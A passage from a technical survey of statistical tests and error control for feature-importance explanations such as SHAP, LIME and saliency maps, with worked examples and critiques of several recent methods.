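be the random change in output when feature j becomes known, and γ its expected value. This γ is exactly the term for coalition C in the formula for conditional SHAP.

Each of the K redrawn outputs is at or above t with probability P(Γ ≤ 0). The expected p-value is therefore

[1 + K × P(Γ ≤ 0)] / (K + 1),

which is close to P(Γ ≤ 0) when K is large.

The quantity 1 − Γ is never negative, because outputs lie between 0 and 1, and it is at least 1 whenever Γ ≤ 0. Its average, 1 − γ, must therefore be at least P(Γ ≤ 0). So for many draws,

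expected p-value ≤ 1 − γ.

With a finite number of draws the bound is 1 − γK/(K + 1).

For negative γ, Teneggi and colleagues use two variance inequalities to prove that the expected p-value is at least γ². A shorter argument gives a stronger bound. Since Γ is never below −1, its average cannot be below −P(Γ ≤ 0), so the expected p-value is at least |γ|. At γ = −0.3, this raises the lower bound from 0.09 to 0.30.

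Teneggi and colleagues derive three regimes from their bounds. At a level of 0.05 they are:

- **γ above 0.95:** the expected p-value is below 0.05, so one can expect to reject the null.
- **γ below −0.22:** the expected p-value is above 0.05, so one should not expect to reject it. With the stronger bound, this regime already begins at −0.05.
- **γ in between:** the contribution alone does not settle the question.

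Most contributions in practice fall in between, where γ and the p-value can be almost unrelated. Here are four invented cases, with p-values for many draws. In all four, the patient's value for j is rare, so it hardly affects the outputs when j is unknown.

| Output with j unknown | Output with j known | γ | Expected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.50 | always 0.51 | 0.01 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 50% of draws, otherwise 0 | 1 in 51% of draws, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
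| 1 in 4% of draws, otherwise 0 | always 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| always 0 | 1 in 90% of draws, otherwise 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The same contribution of 0.01 comes with the strongest possible evidence in one case and no evidence in another. In the third case, knowing j lowers the average output, but the test still rejects at 0.05 because the output is higher than in 96% of the redraws.

The last case has by far the largest contribution, yet its expected p-value is above 0.05. The test still rejects in 90% of runs, because the p-value is almost 0 in those runs and 1 in the rest. Teneggi and colleagues use "expect to reject" to refer to the average p-value, not how often the test rejects.

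### One p-value for all coalitions

With four features, each feature has eight coalitions and so eight tests. The global null for feature j is that all eight nulls are true. Rejecting it means the feature affects the distribution of the output for at least one coalition.

Rejecting as soon as one of the eight p-values reaches 0.05 would cause too many errors. Teneggi and colleagues instead combine them with the Shapley weights w_C:

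p_j = 2 × Σ w_C × p_{j,C}

The factor of 2 is needed because an average of valid p-values may not be valid. Suppose that in 90% of cases two p-values are equal and spread evenly between 0.1 and 1. In the other 10%, one is spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 and the other is 0.1 minus the first. Each is valid on its own, but their average is exactly 0.05 in 10% of cases, and a valid p-value would be 0.05 or lower in at most 5%.

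Twice the average of several valid p-values is always a valid p-value. Suppose the average is at or below c with probability a. On this event, each p-value has a mean of at least a/2, because the lowest values a valid p-value can take on an event of probability a are spread evenly between 0 and a. The average therefore also has a mean of at least a/2 on this event, so c ≥ a/2 and a ≤ 2c. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, trace this result to Rüschendorf and note that no factor smaller than 2 works in general.

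Putting the bound 1 − γ into the formula for p_j turns the weighted sum of contributions into the SHAP score φ. For many draws,

expected p_j ≤ 2(1 − φ).

For the patient, the results are:

| Feature | SHAP score φ | Bound on the expected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.35 | 1.30 |
| Age | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| Height | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| Blood pressure | 0.15 | 1.70 |

Even the bound for weight is useless, because it is above 1 and no p-value can exceed 1. Weight's score of 0.35 therefore doesn't show whether its global null is easy or impossible to reject. Expecting a rejection at the 0.05 level requires a φ of at least 0.975, or slightly more when the number of draws is limited. With fewer than 39 draws, the required φ is above 1.

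This condition is very hard to meet. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the patient's output and the average output, which cannot exceed 1. The patient's four scores add up to exactly 1, so the prediction is already as extreme as possible. If no score is negative, at most one feature per prediction can reach 0.975, and only if the others contribute almost nothing.

Teneggi and colleagues also show that a score close enough to 1 implies small p-values for every coalition. How close it must be depends on the smallest Shapley weight. The result is informative only for scores above 0.917 with four features, and above 0.9999994 with 20.

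The SHAP-XRT paper goes too far in concluding that a feature with a score near −1 does not contribute to the distribution of the output given any coalition. A feature that lowers the output from nearly 1 to nearly 0 changes the distribution as much as any feature could. The p-values are large only because the test is one-sided, and running it on 1 − f would give small ones.

### What the guarantee covers

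The guarantee applies to each coalition's p-value and to the combined p-value p_j, provided the draws come from the correct conditional distributions. An analyst who tests all four features still has to correct for four tests. To select a feature with Bonferroni, its combined p-value must be at most 0.0125, which requires at least 159 redraws per coalition.

Selecting features by a cut-off on SHAP scores does not guarantee control of false selections. The bound 2(1 − φ) describes when a separate test is likely to reject its null hypothesis, so it concerns that test's power and does not limit how often features above the cut-off are null.

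If the global null is true, then for every coalition the output has the same distribution, and so the same average, with and without feature j. Every γ is then zero, and so is φ. Selecting features whose exact conditional SHAP score is not zero therefore never produces a Type-I error for this null. But a score of zero does not imply that the null is true, because positive and negative contributions can cancel, and a distribution can change while its average stays the same.

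False selections must come from somewhere else, such as estimation error. Suppose a program estimates a score from 100 independent differences in output, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error is 0.04, so a feature with a true score of zero will get an estimate above 0.05 about 11% of the time. With 10,000 differences, this practically never happens. The error rate of a cut-off at 0.05 therefore depends on the number of differences, a software setting that few users report.

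The other source is a wrong conditional distribution. Let x₁ and x₂ be two identical features, spread evenly between 0 and 1, in the model

f = 0.5 + 0.36(x₁ − x₂).

The model outputs 0.5 for every real case, so its expected output is 0.5 whichever feature values are known, and the global null is true for both features. Yet for a patient with x₁ = x₂ = 1, marginal SHAP gives scores of 0.18 and −0.18. SHAP-XRT also wrongly flags x₁ if it draws x₁ from its overall distribution while keeping x₂ at 1. Every redrawn x₁ is then below 1 and every redrawn output is below 0.5, so the p-value takes its smallest possible value. This result correctly reflects how the model responds to edited inputs, but rejecting the theorem's null because of it is a Type-I error.

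Even a correct rejection does not show that the model uses the feature, because an unused feature that is correlated with a used one also violates the global null. In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) argue that averaging over coalitions suits attribution but not selection, which should require a feature to matter in every coalition.

The number of coalitions is a practical obstacle, since a model with 20 features has 524,288 of them for each feature. Teneggi and colleagues say that their test does not remove this obstacle, and suggest testing a set of coalitions chosen in advance. The p-value for one such coalition is valid without the others, so the clinician who asked about age can stop after a single test.

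### Experiments on functions and images

Teneggi and colleagues first checked the bounds on a known function of six features, an S-shaped curve applied to a weighted sum. For 1,000 simulated inputs, they plotted the expected p-value for one feature and one coalition against γ. They gave the feature a weight of 2 to illustrate the upper bound and a weight of −2 to illustrate the lower bound.

The second experiment used artificial images, each a 2 × 2 grid of noisy patches. Each patch had about a 16% chance of containing a cross, so half of the images had at least one. Two small neural networks were trained to recognise the images with crosses. Teneggi and colleagues varied the amount of training data and the noise, and measured how often γ was at least 0.95 when the null was false, which is the power of that cut-off. They did not measure how often the cut-off selects a null patch.

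Even a perfect classifier may fail to reach that cut-off. Suppose an image has one cross, and the patch containing it is hidden while the other three are known. If the hidden patch is redrawn from the true distribution, it contains a cross 16% of the time, so revealing the real cross raises the expected output by only 0.84. The rise would be 1 if hidden patches contained only noise. The test is less restricted than the cut-off because it can average several outputs. In this example, its expected p-value is about 0.16 with one output per summary, but about 0.025 with the mean of two, because both redraws would need a cross to match the original.

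The SHAP-XRT paper tests the method on real images, using a network trained to detect trophozoites, a type of infected cell, in 1,425 photographs of blood smears. The network's accuracy on validation images was above 99%. Dividing each photograph into quadrants gives eight coalitions per quadrant, few enough to compute the Shapley values exactly.

In one photograph, only one quadrant contained an infected cell. That quadrant had a score of about 1, and all eight of its p-values were close to zero. In another, two quadrants contained infected cells, and each scored about 0.5. For each of these quadrants, the test rejected the four nulls in which the coalition left out the other infected quadrant. When the coalition included the other infected quadrant, the output was already high, and a second infected cell added nothing.

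The global null is clearly false for both quadrants, but the bound 2(1 − 0.5) = 1 cannot reject it. The combined p-value is also about 1, because it is twice the weighted average and the coalitions with p-values near 0 and those with p-values near 1 each have half of the total weight. Teneggi and colleagues recognise this weakness of averaging and suggest looking for more powerful combinations. A Bonferroni correction would multiply the smallest p-value by eight here and reject easily with enough redraws. With 20 features, though, it would need more than ten million redraws per coalition to reach 0.05.

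Another experiment divided a photograph with six infected cells into 16 regions, with 32,768 tests per region. A region with an infected cell produced rejections mainly for coalitions without other infected cells, while a region without one produced no rejections. The latter result is the closest the experiments come to a check on false selections.

The photographs illustrate the arithmetic better than the guarantee. Teneggi and colleagues hid regions by replacing them with the average training image, as many SHAP programs do, instead of with conditional draws. This makes the outputs deterministic, so the algorithm, taken literally, would give the smallest possible p-value for any increase in output, however small, and 1 otherwise.

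### Concepts and betting

Teneggi and Sulam's null for the concepts in a single image has the same form as the SHAP-XRT null, but uses a coalition of concepts instead of a coalition of features. They also test a marginal and a conditional null for a population of images, replacing the outcome with the model's output and the features with the amounts of the concepts. For example, the output for "dog" may be associated with "stick" in general, but not once "tail" and "paws" are known.

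Each step of the betting test multiplies the current wealth by 1 + vκ, where v is the fraction staked and κ is a payoff between −1 and 1. For a single image, the payoff is

κ = tanh[ρ(output with the concept fixed) − ρ(output without it)].

The function ρ is learned from earlier draws and is higher for outputs that have been more typical with the concept fixed. If the null is true, the two outputs are interchangeable, so the payoff averages zero whatever ρ is. With half the wealth staked and a steady payoff of 0.6, wealth grows by 30% per step and passes 20 at the twelfth step. Unlike SHAP-XRT, the test detects decreases as well as increases.

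In simulations with known distributions, Teneggi and Sulam ran each test 100 times on up to 1,000 samples at a level of 0.05. The tests kept the rate of false rejections within that level, and they needed fewer samples to reject when the dependence was stronger. Power depended on the kernel, the similarity measure used to build ρ. With a linear kernel, the conditional test never rejected, however strong the dependence.

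A harder simulation used images of coloured digits in a 4 × 4 grid. The number of red threes depended on the numbers of green fives and orange threes, but the green fives made no difference if there were no orange threes. A network learned to count every kind of digit with more than 99% accuracy. For the network's count of red threes, the single-image test rejected the null hypothesis for green fives almost every time when the image had orange threes, and controlled the error rate when it had none.

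Teneggi and Sulam contrast this with Grad-CAM, a saliency method that highlighted only the red threes, and argue that such maps can mislead users because they don't show the dependence on green fives. But a network can count red threes perfectly without looking at anything else. The test rejects because green fives and red threes occur together in the data, so fixing one changes the likely number of the other. This is again the problem of the unused but correlated feature, and Grad-CAM gives the better answer here to a user who asks what the network relies on.

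On real photographs of animals, Teneggi and Sulam tested 20 concepts per species, ten common in its photographs and ten absent, and counted the ten highest-ranked as important. Agreement with the annotations, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for the marginal test, 0.57 for the conditional test and 0.53 for an existing method based on linear models. Choosing ten concepts at random would give 0.5 on average. These scores count the selection of an absent concept as an error, but an absent concept is not necessarily null, since a model may use the absence of water to recognise a land animal.

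The single-image test did much better on photographs of birds, with agreement of 0.93 when one or two other concepts were fixed and 0.88 with four. Its task was easier because it used human annotations of each bird's features instead of a model's estimates. Teneggi and Sulam repeated the test 100 times per concept with random sets of other concepts, and selected a concept if the share of rejections exceeded 0.05. They call this statistically valid, but the guarantee applies to each test, not to the share of rejections. A null concept that the test rejects exactly 5% of the time would exceed the cut-off in about 38% of such experiments. Betting tests usually reject true nulls less often than they are allowed to, so the actual error rate may be much lower.

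## P-values that account for the selection step

An ordinary p-value tends to be too small when an analyst selects and tests a feature on the same data. Selective inference corrects this by considering only the datasets that would have led to the same selection. Statisticians call the result a selective p-value, and the uncorrected one a naive p-value.

### The largest of ten numbers

Suppose ten genes each have a normally distributed test score with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 if the gene is irrelevant. An analyst picks the gene with the highest score and rejects its null hypothesis if the score is above 1.645. The score of an irrelevant gene chosen in advance would exceed that limit 5% of the time. But if all ten genes are irrelevant and their scores are independent, the highest score exceeds it with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

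The correction uses the second-highest score, c. With the other nine scores as they are, the analyst would have picked the same gene only if its score had been above c. Under the null, the winning score therefore follows the part of the normal curve above c, rescaled to a total probability of 1. For a winning score of z,

selective p = P(Z ≥ z) / P(Z ≥ c),

where Z has a standard normal distribution. If the winning gene is irrelevant, this p-value is at or below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time for every value of c, and so also 5% of the time overall. This is true even if some of the other genes matter.

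| Highest score | Second highest | Naive p | Selective p | Bonferroni (naive p × 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.029 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.0013 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.0013 | 0.72 | 0.013 |

The last row shows that conditioning on the selection can reduce power. The selected gene had to score above 2.9, so its score of 3.0 is unremarkable and the selective p-value is large, even though both genes probably matter. The Bonferroni correction does not depend on the second-highest score, and it rejects the null easily.

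The correction also requires the right noise level. If the standard deviation is 1.25 but the analyst assumes it is 1, the selective test with c = 1.2 rejects a true null about 13% of the time instead of 5%.

The UK Biobank mortality study avoided the bias by testing on separate data. In *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference*, Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2023) list two drawbacks of this approach besides the smaller sample size: it requires independent and identically distributed observations, and it cannot assess a single case, such as the saliency map of one image. In *si4onnx*, Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) also reject shuffling the pixels to simulate an image with nothing in it, because if a few pixels carry a strong signal, a network may still highlight them after shuffling.

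### Testing a salient region

Miwa and colleagues apply selective inference to the region that a saliency map highlights. Their example is a brain scan from a possible tumour patient, which they compare with a reference scan from a healthy person. They treat each scan as a fixed but unknown signal plus noise:

X = s + ε and X_ref = s_ref + ε_ref.

The noise is independent across pixels and normally distributed with a known standard deviation σ. The salient region contains every pixel whose saliency is at or above a threshold τ. Miwa and colleagues compute saliency with class activation mapping (CAM), which scores each part of an image by how much it adds to the network's score for a class.

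They test two versions of the null hypothesis. The first is that the two scans have the same average signal in the region, and the second is that they have the same signal at every pixel in the region. For the first, the test statistic z is the difference between the two observed averages. If the region had been fixed in advance and contained m pixels, z would be normally distributed under the null with mean 0 and standard deviation σ√(2/m).

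But the network selected the region from the patient's scan, and with different noise it could have selected another. The selective p-value should therefore include only noise that leads to the same region. An image has thousands of pixels, so searching all possible scans is infeasible.

Miwa and colleagues hold everything except z fixed, so they only have to search along a line. Raising z by 1 then brightens each pixel of the region by ½ in the patient's scan and darkens it by ½ in the reference scan. They find every value of z at which the network would have highlighted the same region, and compute the p-value over those values alone. The p-value is still valid with this extra conditioning, for the same reason that it was valid when the other nine scores were held fixed in the gene example.

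For example, suppose σ = 1, the region has 50 pixels, and the patient's average is higher by 0.5. The standard deviation of z is then 0.2, and the naive p-value is 0.012. If the network highlights this region only when z is above 0.45, the selective p-value is 0.51, because almost any scan for which the network highlights this region would show a difference of about that size. If the network highlights it whenever z is above −0.1, the selective p-value is 0.009.

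### How the network's behaviour becomes computable

Finding those values of z is possible because many image networks are piecewise linear. Convolutions are linear, and a ReLU unit, a standard component of neural networks, outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If a unit's input along the line is 3 − 2z, the unit switches off at z = 1.5. Between one switch and the next, every pixel's saliency changes linearly with z. If a pixel's saliency is 0.4 + 0.8z and τ = 1, the pixel joins the region at z = 0.75.

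The algorithm therefore works along the line in stretches:

1. Start at one end and run the network.
2. Calculate how far z can rise before any unit switches or any pixel crosses the threshold.
3. Keep this stretch if the region is the same as the one in the real scan.
4. Move just past the end of the stretch and repeat.

Under the null, z follows a normal distribution truncated to the intervals the algorithm kept. For the hypothesis about every pixel, the statistic is the length of the vector of differences, and a chi distribution replaces the normal one.

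A method that needs less computation keeps only the stretch that contains the real scan. Its p-values are still valid, but it conditions on the state of every unit in the network as well as on the region, which reduces power. Statisticians call this over-conditioning. In the last example, if the stretch ran only from 0.4 to 0.6, the p-value would rise from 0.009 to 0.23.

Searching the whole line can be slow, and no program can search all of an infinite line. Shiraishi and colleagues therefore calculate bounds on the p-value from the part already searched. Suppose the stretches kept so far have a probability of 0.3, of which 0.003 belongs to differences at least as large as the real one, and the unsearched part has a probability of 0.01, all of it at such large differences. The p-value is 0.003/0.3 = 0.01 if the unsearched part never produces the same region, and 0.013/0.31 = 0.042 if it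 always does. Both are below 0.05, so the analyst can stop searching and reject the null.

### Results on noise and brain scans

Miwa and colleagues measured the Type-I error rate by generating 1,000 images of pure noise and 1,000 reference images at each of four sizes from 64 to 4,096 pixels. At a significance level of 0.05, the selective test controlled the error rate for both versions of the null hypothesis, and the naive test did not. Over-conditioning and the Bonferroni correction also controlled it.

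To measure power, they added signals of four strengths to a randomly placed region in images of 256 pixels. The selective test had the highest power in every case, followed by over-conditioning and then Bonferroni. Bonferroni was a weak baseline, however, because it corrected for all 2²⁵⁶ possible regions, so a difference had to be about 19 standard errors from zero to be significant.

The brain scans came from a dataset of 939 images with tumours and 941 without. In one tumour-free scan, the naive p-value for the highlighted region was 0.00 and the selective p-value was 0.43. Four other examples show the same pattern:

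| Scan | Null hypothesis | Naive p | Selective p |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tumour | same average | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Tumour | same average | 0.00 | 0.0002 |
| No tumour | same at every pixel | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Tumour | same at every pixel | 0.00 | 0.0015 |

Miwa and colleagues set aside 50 scans of each kind for such demonstrations, but they show individual examples and do not report how often the test was right. The evidence for error control therefore comes from the theorem and the simulated noise.

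The theorem is exact for images of any size, as long as the noise model is correct and the search covers the line. It bounds the Type-I error rate for one region in one image. Only the pixel noise varies between repetitions, while the patient, the reference person and the network stay the same. Independent noise is a strong assumption for a processed scan. If the noise in every pair of the region's 50 pixels had a correlation of 0.1, the true standard deviation of z would be about 2.4 times the assumed one.

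### A difference in the image, not in the network

The null hypothesis is about how the pixels of two scans compare, not how the network uses them. For example, a network might classify a scan as healthy because a certain structure looks normal. The null would be true of that region because it matches the reference, even though the network relied on it.

But the p-values would be just as valid for a network with random weights. If its salient region happened to cover a tumour, the test could correctly reject the null even though the network had learned nothing about tumours. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the highlighted part of the image differs from the reference. The test doesn't address the marginal, conditional or model null, and it can't show that the saliency map explains the prediction correctly.

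Even when used to detect tumours, the test depends heavily on the reference image. Healthy people's brains differ in shape, and a slight difference in head position can put different tissue at the same pixel. The null hypothesis is then false even without a tumour, so rejecting it is statistically correct but medically misleading.

### The si4onnx package

Katsuoka and colleagues' si4onnx makes these tests available for other networks. A user saves a trained network in ONNX, a common file format, and the package works out the stretches automatically. It offers three ways of finding a region:

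- CAM applied to a classifier
- a segmentation network that outlines objects
- a network trained on normal images, which reconstructs the input as if it were normal and highlights large differences from the original

The user can compare the region's average with that of the rest of the image, the surrounding pixels or the same region in a reference image. The first two comparisons need only one image, but they change the null hypothesis. In a brain scan, different tissues have different brightness, so a healthy region may differ from the rest of the brain.

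Katsuoka and colleagues tested one combination for each of the three ways of finding a region, using 500 noise images of 16 × 16 pixels. In all three tests, the selective p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be under the null, while the naive ones were too small. The selective test had high power when the images contained a strong signal. Users can give the package a full table of noise correlations instead of assuming independent pixels, but they have to know these correlations or estimate them from separate data.

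The network must use only operations that the package supports, which are mostly linear or piecewise linear. An S-shaped function at the output is allowed, because the package can convert the threshold instead. Miwa and colleagues suggest approximating other curved functions with straight pieces, but the p-values are then only as accurate as the approximation. The number of stretches can in theory grow exponentially with the number of units. Katsuoka and colleagues say that it does not necessarily grow that fast in practice, but that larger networks still take longer.

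### The φ-test

The φ-test, proposed in December 2025, uses SHAP to select features and then tests them in a regression. Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* that the original version treated the selected features as fixed in advance, even though it aimed to do selective inference. This is the same mistake as treating the best of ten genes as if it had been the only candidate.

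Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, describe the revised procedure:

1. Compute SHAP values for a sample of cases and keep the k features with the highest mean absolute values.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the model's output f(x) from these features.
3. Compute a p-value for each coefficient, using standard errors that remain valid when the size of the regression's errors varies between cases.

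The null hypothesis is that a feature's coefficient is zero in the best linear approximation to the model's output, given the other selected features. The guarantee is approximate. Kim and colleagues prove that the estimated coefficients are normally distributed in large samples for a fixed set of features. They state that their p-values do not account for the SHAP selection.

With many cases and a clear gap between the k-th and the next SHAP score, the selection step would pick the same features nearly every time, so ignoring it does little harm. A bigger limitation is that testing whether a feature's coefficient is zero does not test whether the model uses that feature. If f = x₁² and x₁ is symmetric around zero, the coefficient of x₁ is zero, although x₁ completely determines the output. If x₂ is a noisy copy of x₁², it gets a positive coefficient even though the model never uses it.

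A small p-value also doesn't show that a feature is related to the real outcome. Suppose a model has learned f = x₁ + 0.02x₂, where x₂ is irrelevant to the outcome and got its weight by chance. If both features pass the SHAP screening, the regression reproduces the model exactly, so the standard errors and the p-value for x₂ are zero. The p-value correctly shows that the model uses x₂, but it is not evidence that x₂ is a biomarker.

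In a simulation with 100 repetitions, the table gave a clear direction to 7.3% of the features that had none by design. A second experiment used seven real datasets with simulated outcomes and checked whether each coefficient's confidence interval contained the full-sample coefficient. In six datasets, at least 97% of the intervals did. On California house prices, only 75% did, well below the nominal 95%.

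The method is more convincing as a description of a model. With the real California house prices, average household occupancy had the second-highest SHAP score, but its coefficient was close to zero (p = 0.56). Someone who saw only the SHAP ranking might have assumed that higher occupancy consistently raises or lowers the predicted price.

### Exact p-values for Shapley-weighted selection

Shida and colleagues' method, from November 2026, does account for the selection. It replaces SHAP values with a score for how much a feature helps to fit the outcome:

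1. For each feature j and each coalition of other features, fit one regression with the coalition alone and another with j added.
2. Record how much adding j reduces the loss, which is the squared error plus a penalty on large weights.
3. Average these reductions with the Shapley weights.
4. Select the k features with the highest averages.

The regressions can fit curves because they use bell-shaped functions of the features. Cross-validation sets the size of the penalty. Even irrelevant features almost always score above zero, as they do with mean absolute SHAP values.

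The null hypothesis is that adding feature j to a regression on any subset of the other selected features would not reduce the loss if the outcomes contained no noise. To test this, Shida and colleagues split the outcomes into a part that j could help explain in at least one of these regressions and a remainder. Under the null, the first part is pure noise, and its length R divided by the noise's standard deviation follows a chi distribution.

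As with images, the method fixes everything except R, so each comparison that determined the selection becomes a quadratic inequality in R. With ten features, two of them selected, and 17 possible penalties, there are 32 inequalities and at most 65 intervals to check.

Suppose R is 2.5 and the chi distribution has two degrees of freedom. The naive p-value is exp(−2.5²/2) = 0.044. Suppose also that the procedure would have selected the same features and penalty only if R were at most 1 or at least 2. The probability of R falling in either range is 0.529, so the selective p-value is 0.044/0.529 = 0.083, and the result is no longer significant at 0.05.

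The guarantee is exact even for small samples, but it assumes that the feature values are fixed and that the noise in the outcomes is independent and normally distributed with a known variance. The bound applies to one selected feature, which the analyst must choose without looking at the outcomes again. Testing the highest-scoring feature would require another condition, and reporting several features would require a correction for multiple testing.

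Shida and colleagues simulated ten settings in which no feature mattered, with 10,000 datasets per setting and a significance level of 0.05. The selective test rejected between 4.6% and 5.2% of the time, while the naive test rejected 14% to 26% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for all 1,530 combinations of penalty, selected pair and tested feature rejected at most 0.04% of the time.

When one feature mattered, the selective test had higher power than Bonferroni in every setting with 20 or 40 observations. With 60 observations and the strongest signal, Bonferroni had slightly higher power. These comparisons count only datasets in which the relevant feature was selected and then drawn for testing. In the hardest setting, the method selected that feature in only about 27% of datasets, while choosing two of the ten features at random would select it in 20%.

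### When two features share one null

A more basic problem is that the null hypothesis does not separate the selected features from each other. Shida and colleagues show that two correlated features can share the same null. Suppose the outcome depends only on x₁, and x₂ is noise selected by chance. In any real sample the two have some small correlation, perhaps 0.05, so x₂ reduces the loss slightly when used alone, which makes the null false for x₂.

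However, the effect on the test is substantial. In their example, with one function per feature, x₁ and x₂ could help to explain the same part of the outcomes, so they get identical p-values. If x₁ has a strong effect, the test rejects both nulls. The same generally happens when the method selects two features with several functions each, as in the simulations.

Selecting x₂ is then not a Type-I error under the stated null, but most users would call it a false selection. This problem could not show up in the simulations, because no feature mattered in the null settings and the power results cover only tests of the relevant feature.

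Shida and colleagues also applied the method to samples from eight real datasets. With 20 observations, the rejection rate ranged from 11% to 77% across the datasets, and with 60 it rose to between 26% and 98%. They set the noise variance equal to the total variance of the outcome, which is too high if the features predict anything. They acknowledge that the results do not verify error control on real data.

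The method must also fit regressions for every coalition of features, so it cannot yet handle the gene panels where false selections are a particular concern. Sampling coalitions, as Kernel SHAP does, would be faster, but Shida and colleagues leave larger numbers of features to future work.

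## Error control for rankings and for the size of SHAP values

LIME and Kernel SHAP usually rely on random sampling, so their scores are estimates of what unlimited sampling would give. Several methods measure the error in these estimates, and some bound the probability of ranking the features wrongly. These guarantees cover the accuracy of the scores, not whether the features are relevant to the outcome.

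### How often the top feature changes

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) used LIME to explain the same prediction about a breast tumour 20 times, with 1,000 altered copies of the input each time. The top feature was the same in 61% of pairs of runs. The same two features always filled the first two places, so one must have come first in 15 runs and the other in five. For a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs, the top feature was the same in only 37% of pairs for one patient and 31% for another.

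Their remedy, S-LIME, uses a test to choose the number of copies. LIME can select features one at a time, adding the one most correlated with the part of the output not yet explained. At each step, S-LIME tests whether a repeat run would probably reverse the order of the two leading candidates. If so, it draws more copies and starts again. For example, if the lead is 0.8 standard errors and the threshold is 1.645, the number of copies rises by a factor of (1.645/0.8)², from 1,000 to about 4,200.

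With up to 10,000 copies, the first four features for the tumour were the same in every run. But Zhou and colleagues test only the two leading candidates and do not correct for the number of tests, so the chosen significance level does not bound the error rate for the whole list.

In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) calculate an interval for each feature's score. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, treat the model's output as a weighted sum of the features plus normally distributed error. To check the 95% intervals, they calculated them from 100 perturbed copies of the input and took the score from 10,000 copies as the true value. Depending on the data, the intervals contained this value 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% of the time for BayesSHAP.

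Each interval covers only one feature, so together the intervals do not guarantee a correct ranking. They are more useful for deciding how much sampling to do. Slack and colleagues estimated that pictures of the digit 4 required between 200 and 20,000 extra copies, depending on the picture and the precision wanted.

### Testing the top K

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) bounds the error rate for the ranking. It tests whether the top K features are in the right order, or whether they are the right K features in any order. The tests assume that each estimated score is normally distributed around its true value with a known standard error, and that the errors for different features are independent.

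The null hypothesis for the top feature is that at least one other feature has a true score as high or higher. Suppose three features have estimated scores of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.10, each with an independent standard error of 0.02. The first feature leads the second by 0.06. This difference has a standard error of 0.02 × √2 = 0.028, so the lead is about 2.1 standard errors, and the ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.017. However, if the first two features were tied, either could have come out ahead, so the correct p-value is twice as large, 0.034, which is still significant at the 0.05 level.

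If the standard errors are equal, this comparison with the runner-up is enough for any number of features, because adding features makes it harder for one of them to gain a large lead by chance. A Bonferroni correction for every ordered pair of 20 features would require a lead of 3.65 standard errors instead of 1.96.

Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker (2025), in *Gaussian Rank Verification*, developed the test for unequal standard errors. Let x₁ be the highest score and xⱼ the score of a competitor, with standard errors σ₁ and σⱼ. The p-value for this pair is

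pⱼ = P(X ≥ x₁) / P(X ≥ cⱼ),

where X is normal with mean (σⱼ²x₁ + σ₁²xⱼ)/(σ₁² + σⱼ²) and standard deviation σ₁²/√(σ₁² + σⱼ²). The cut-off cⱼ is the larger of that mean and the highest score among the remaining features. This is a selective p-value, conditional on the same feature winning.

The top feature must beat every competitor, so its p-value is the largest of the pⱼ, which may not come from the runner-up. Suppose the top two scores are 0.30 and 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.01, and the third is 0.19 with a standard error of 0.10. The top feature leads the runner-up by about seven standard errors, but the third score is so uncertain that the p-value for that comparison is 0.27, and the test cannot verify the top feature.

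To verify an order, the procedure tests the first feature against all the others, then the second against those below it, and so on until a test fails to reject. To verify a set, it tests each of the K features against each feature outside the set, and every test must reject. If the set is wrong, at least one of these null hypotheses is true, so the set passes only if the test of that hypothesis falsely rejects it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that neither procedure needs further correction for the number of tests.

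The estimates are independent if the program draws separate samples for each feature, but Kernel SHAP uses the same samples for all features. *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (2025) extends the test for the top feature to correlated estimates.

### Sampling until the ranking passes

If a ranking fails the test, drawing more samples and retesting until it passes raises the error rate, because each new test is another chance of a false rejection. Goldwasser and Hooker propose two algorithms to deal with this.

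SPRT-SHAP keeps all the samples and requires stronger evidence. It calculates how many times more likely the data are if the lead is real than if there is no lead, and stops when this ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, where β is the accepted rate of missing a real lead. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the ratio must reach 16, which requires a lead of about 2.6 standard errors over the runner-up.

The classical guarantee for such a ratio holds only if the size of the lead under the alternative hypothesis is fixed in advance. SPRT-SHAP estimates that size from the same data at every check, so the guarantee does not apply. When two features are tied, the probability of declaring a winner exceeds 5% after about 15 evenly spaced checks, and approaches 1 if sampling never ends. Limiting the total number of samples keeps the error rate down in practice.

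StableSHAP discards the samples for the two features it could not separate and draws new ones for both. The required number per feature is about

(1.96 / estimated lead)² × (s₁² + s₂²)

for α = 0.05, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of a single draw. With a lead of 0.03 and standard deviations of 0.4, that is about 1,370 draws. Discarding the old samples makes the attempts independent, but their error rates still add up. For two tied features, two attempts at the 0.05 level produce a winner almost 10% of the time. The limit on samples again helps, because a small lead soon uses up the budget.

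### Results on five datasets

Goldwasser and Hooker trained neural networks on five tabular datasets with 12 to 30 features, covering income, bank marketing, credit and two kinds of breast cancer data. They chose 30 inputs from each dataset and computed SHAP scores 50 times per input. They measured each input's FWER as the share of its 50 runs in which the test verified a wrong order or a wrong set of five.

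They applied both tests after the fact at three target levels, using two ways of estimating SHAP scores. In all 60 combinations, the FWER stayed within the target for every input. The highest rates were 4% at a target of 5%, 8% at 10% and 12% at 20%. These results include Kernel SHAP, whose scores are not quite independent.

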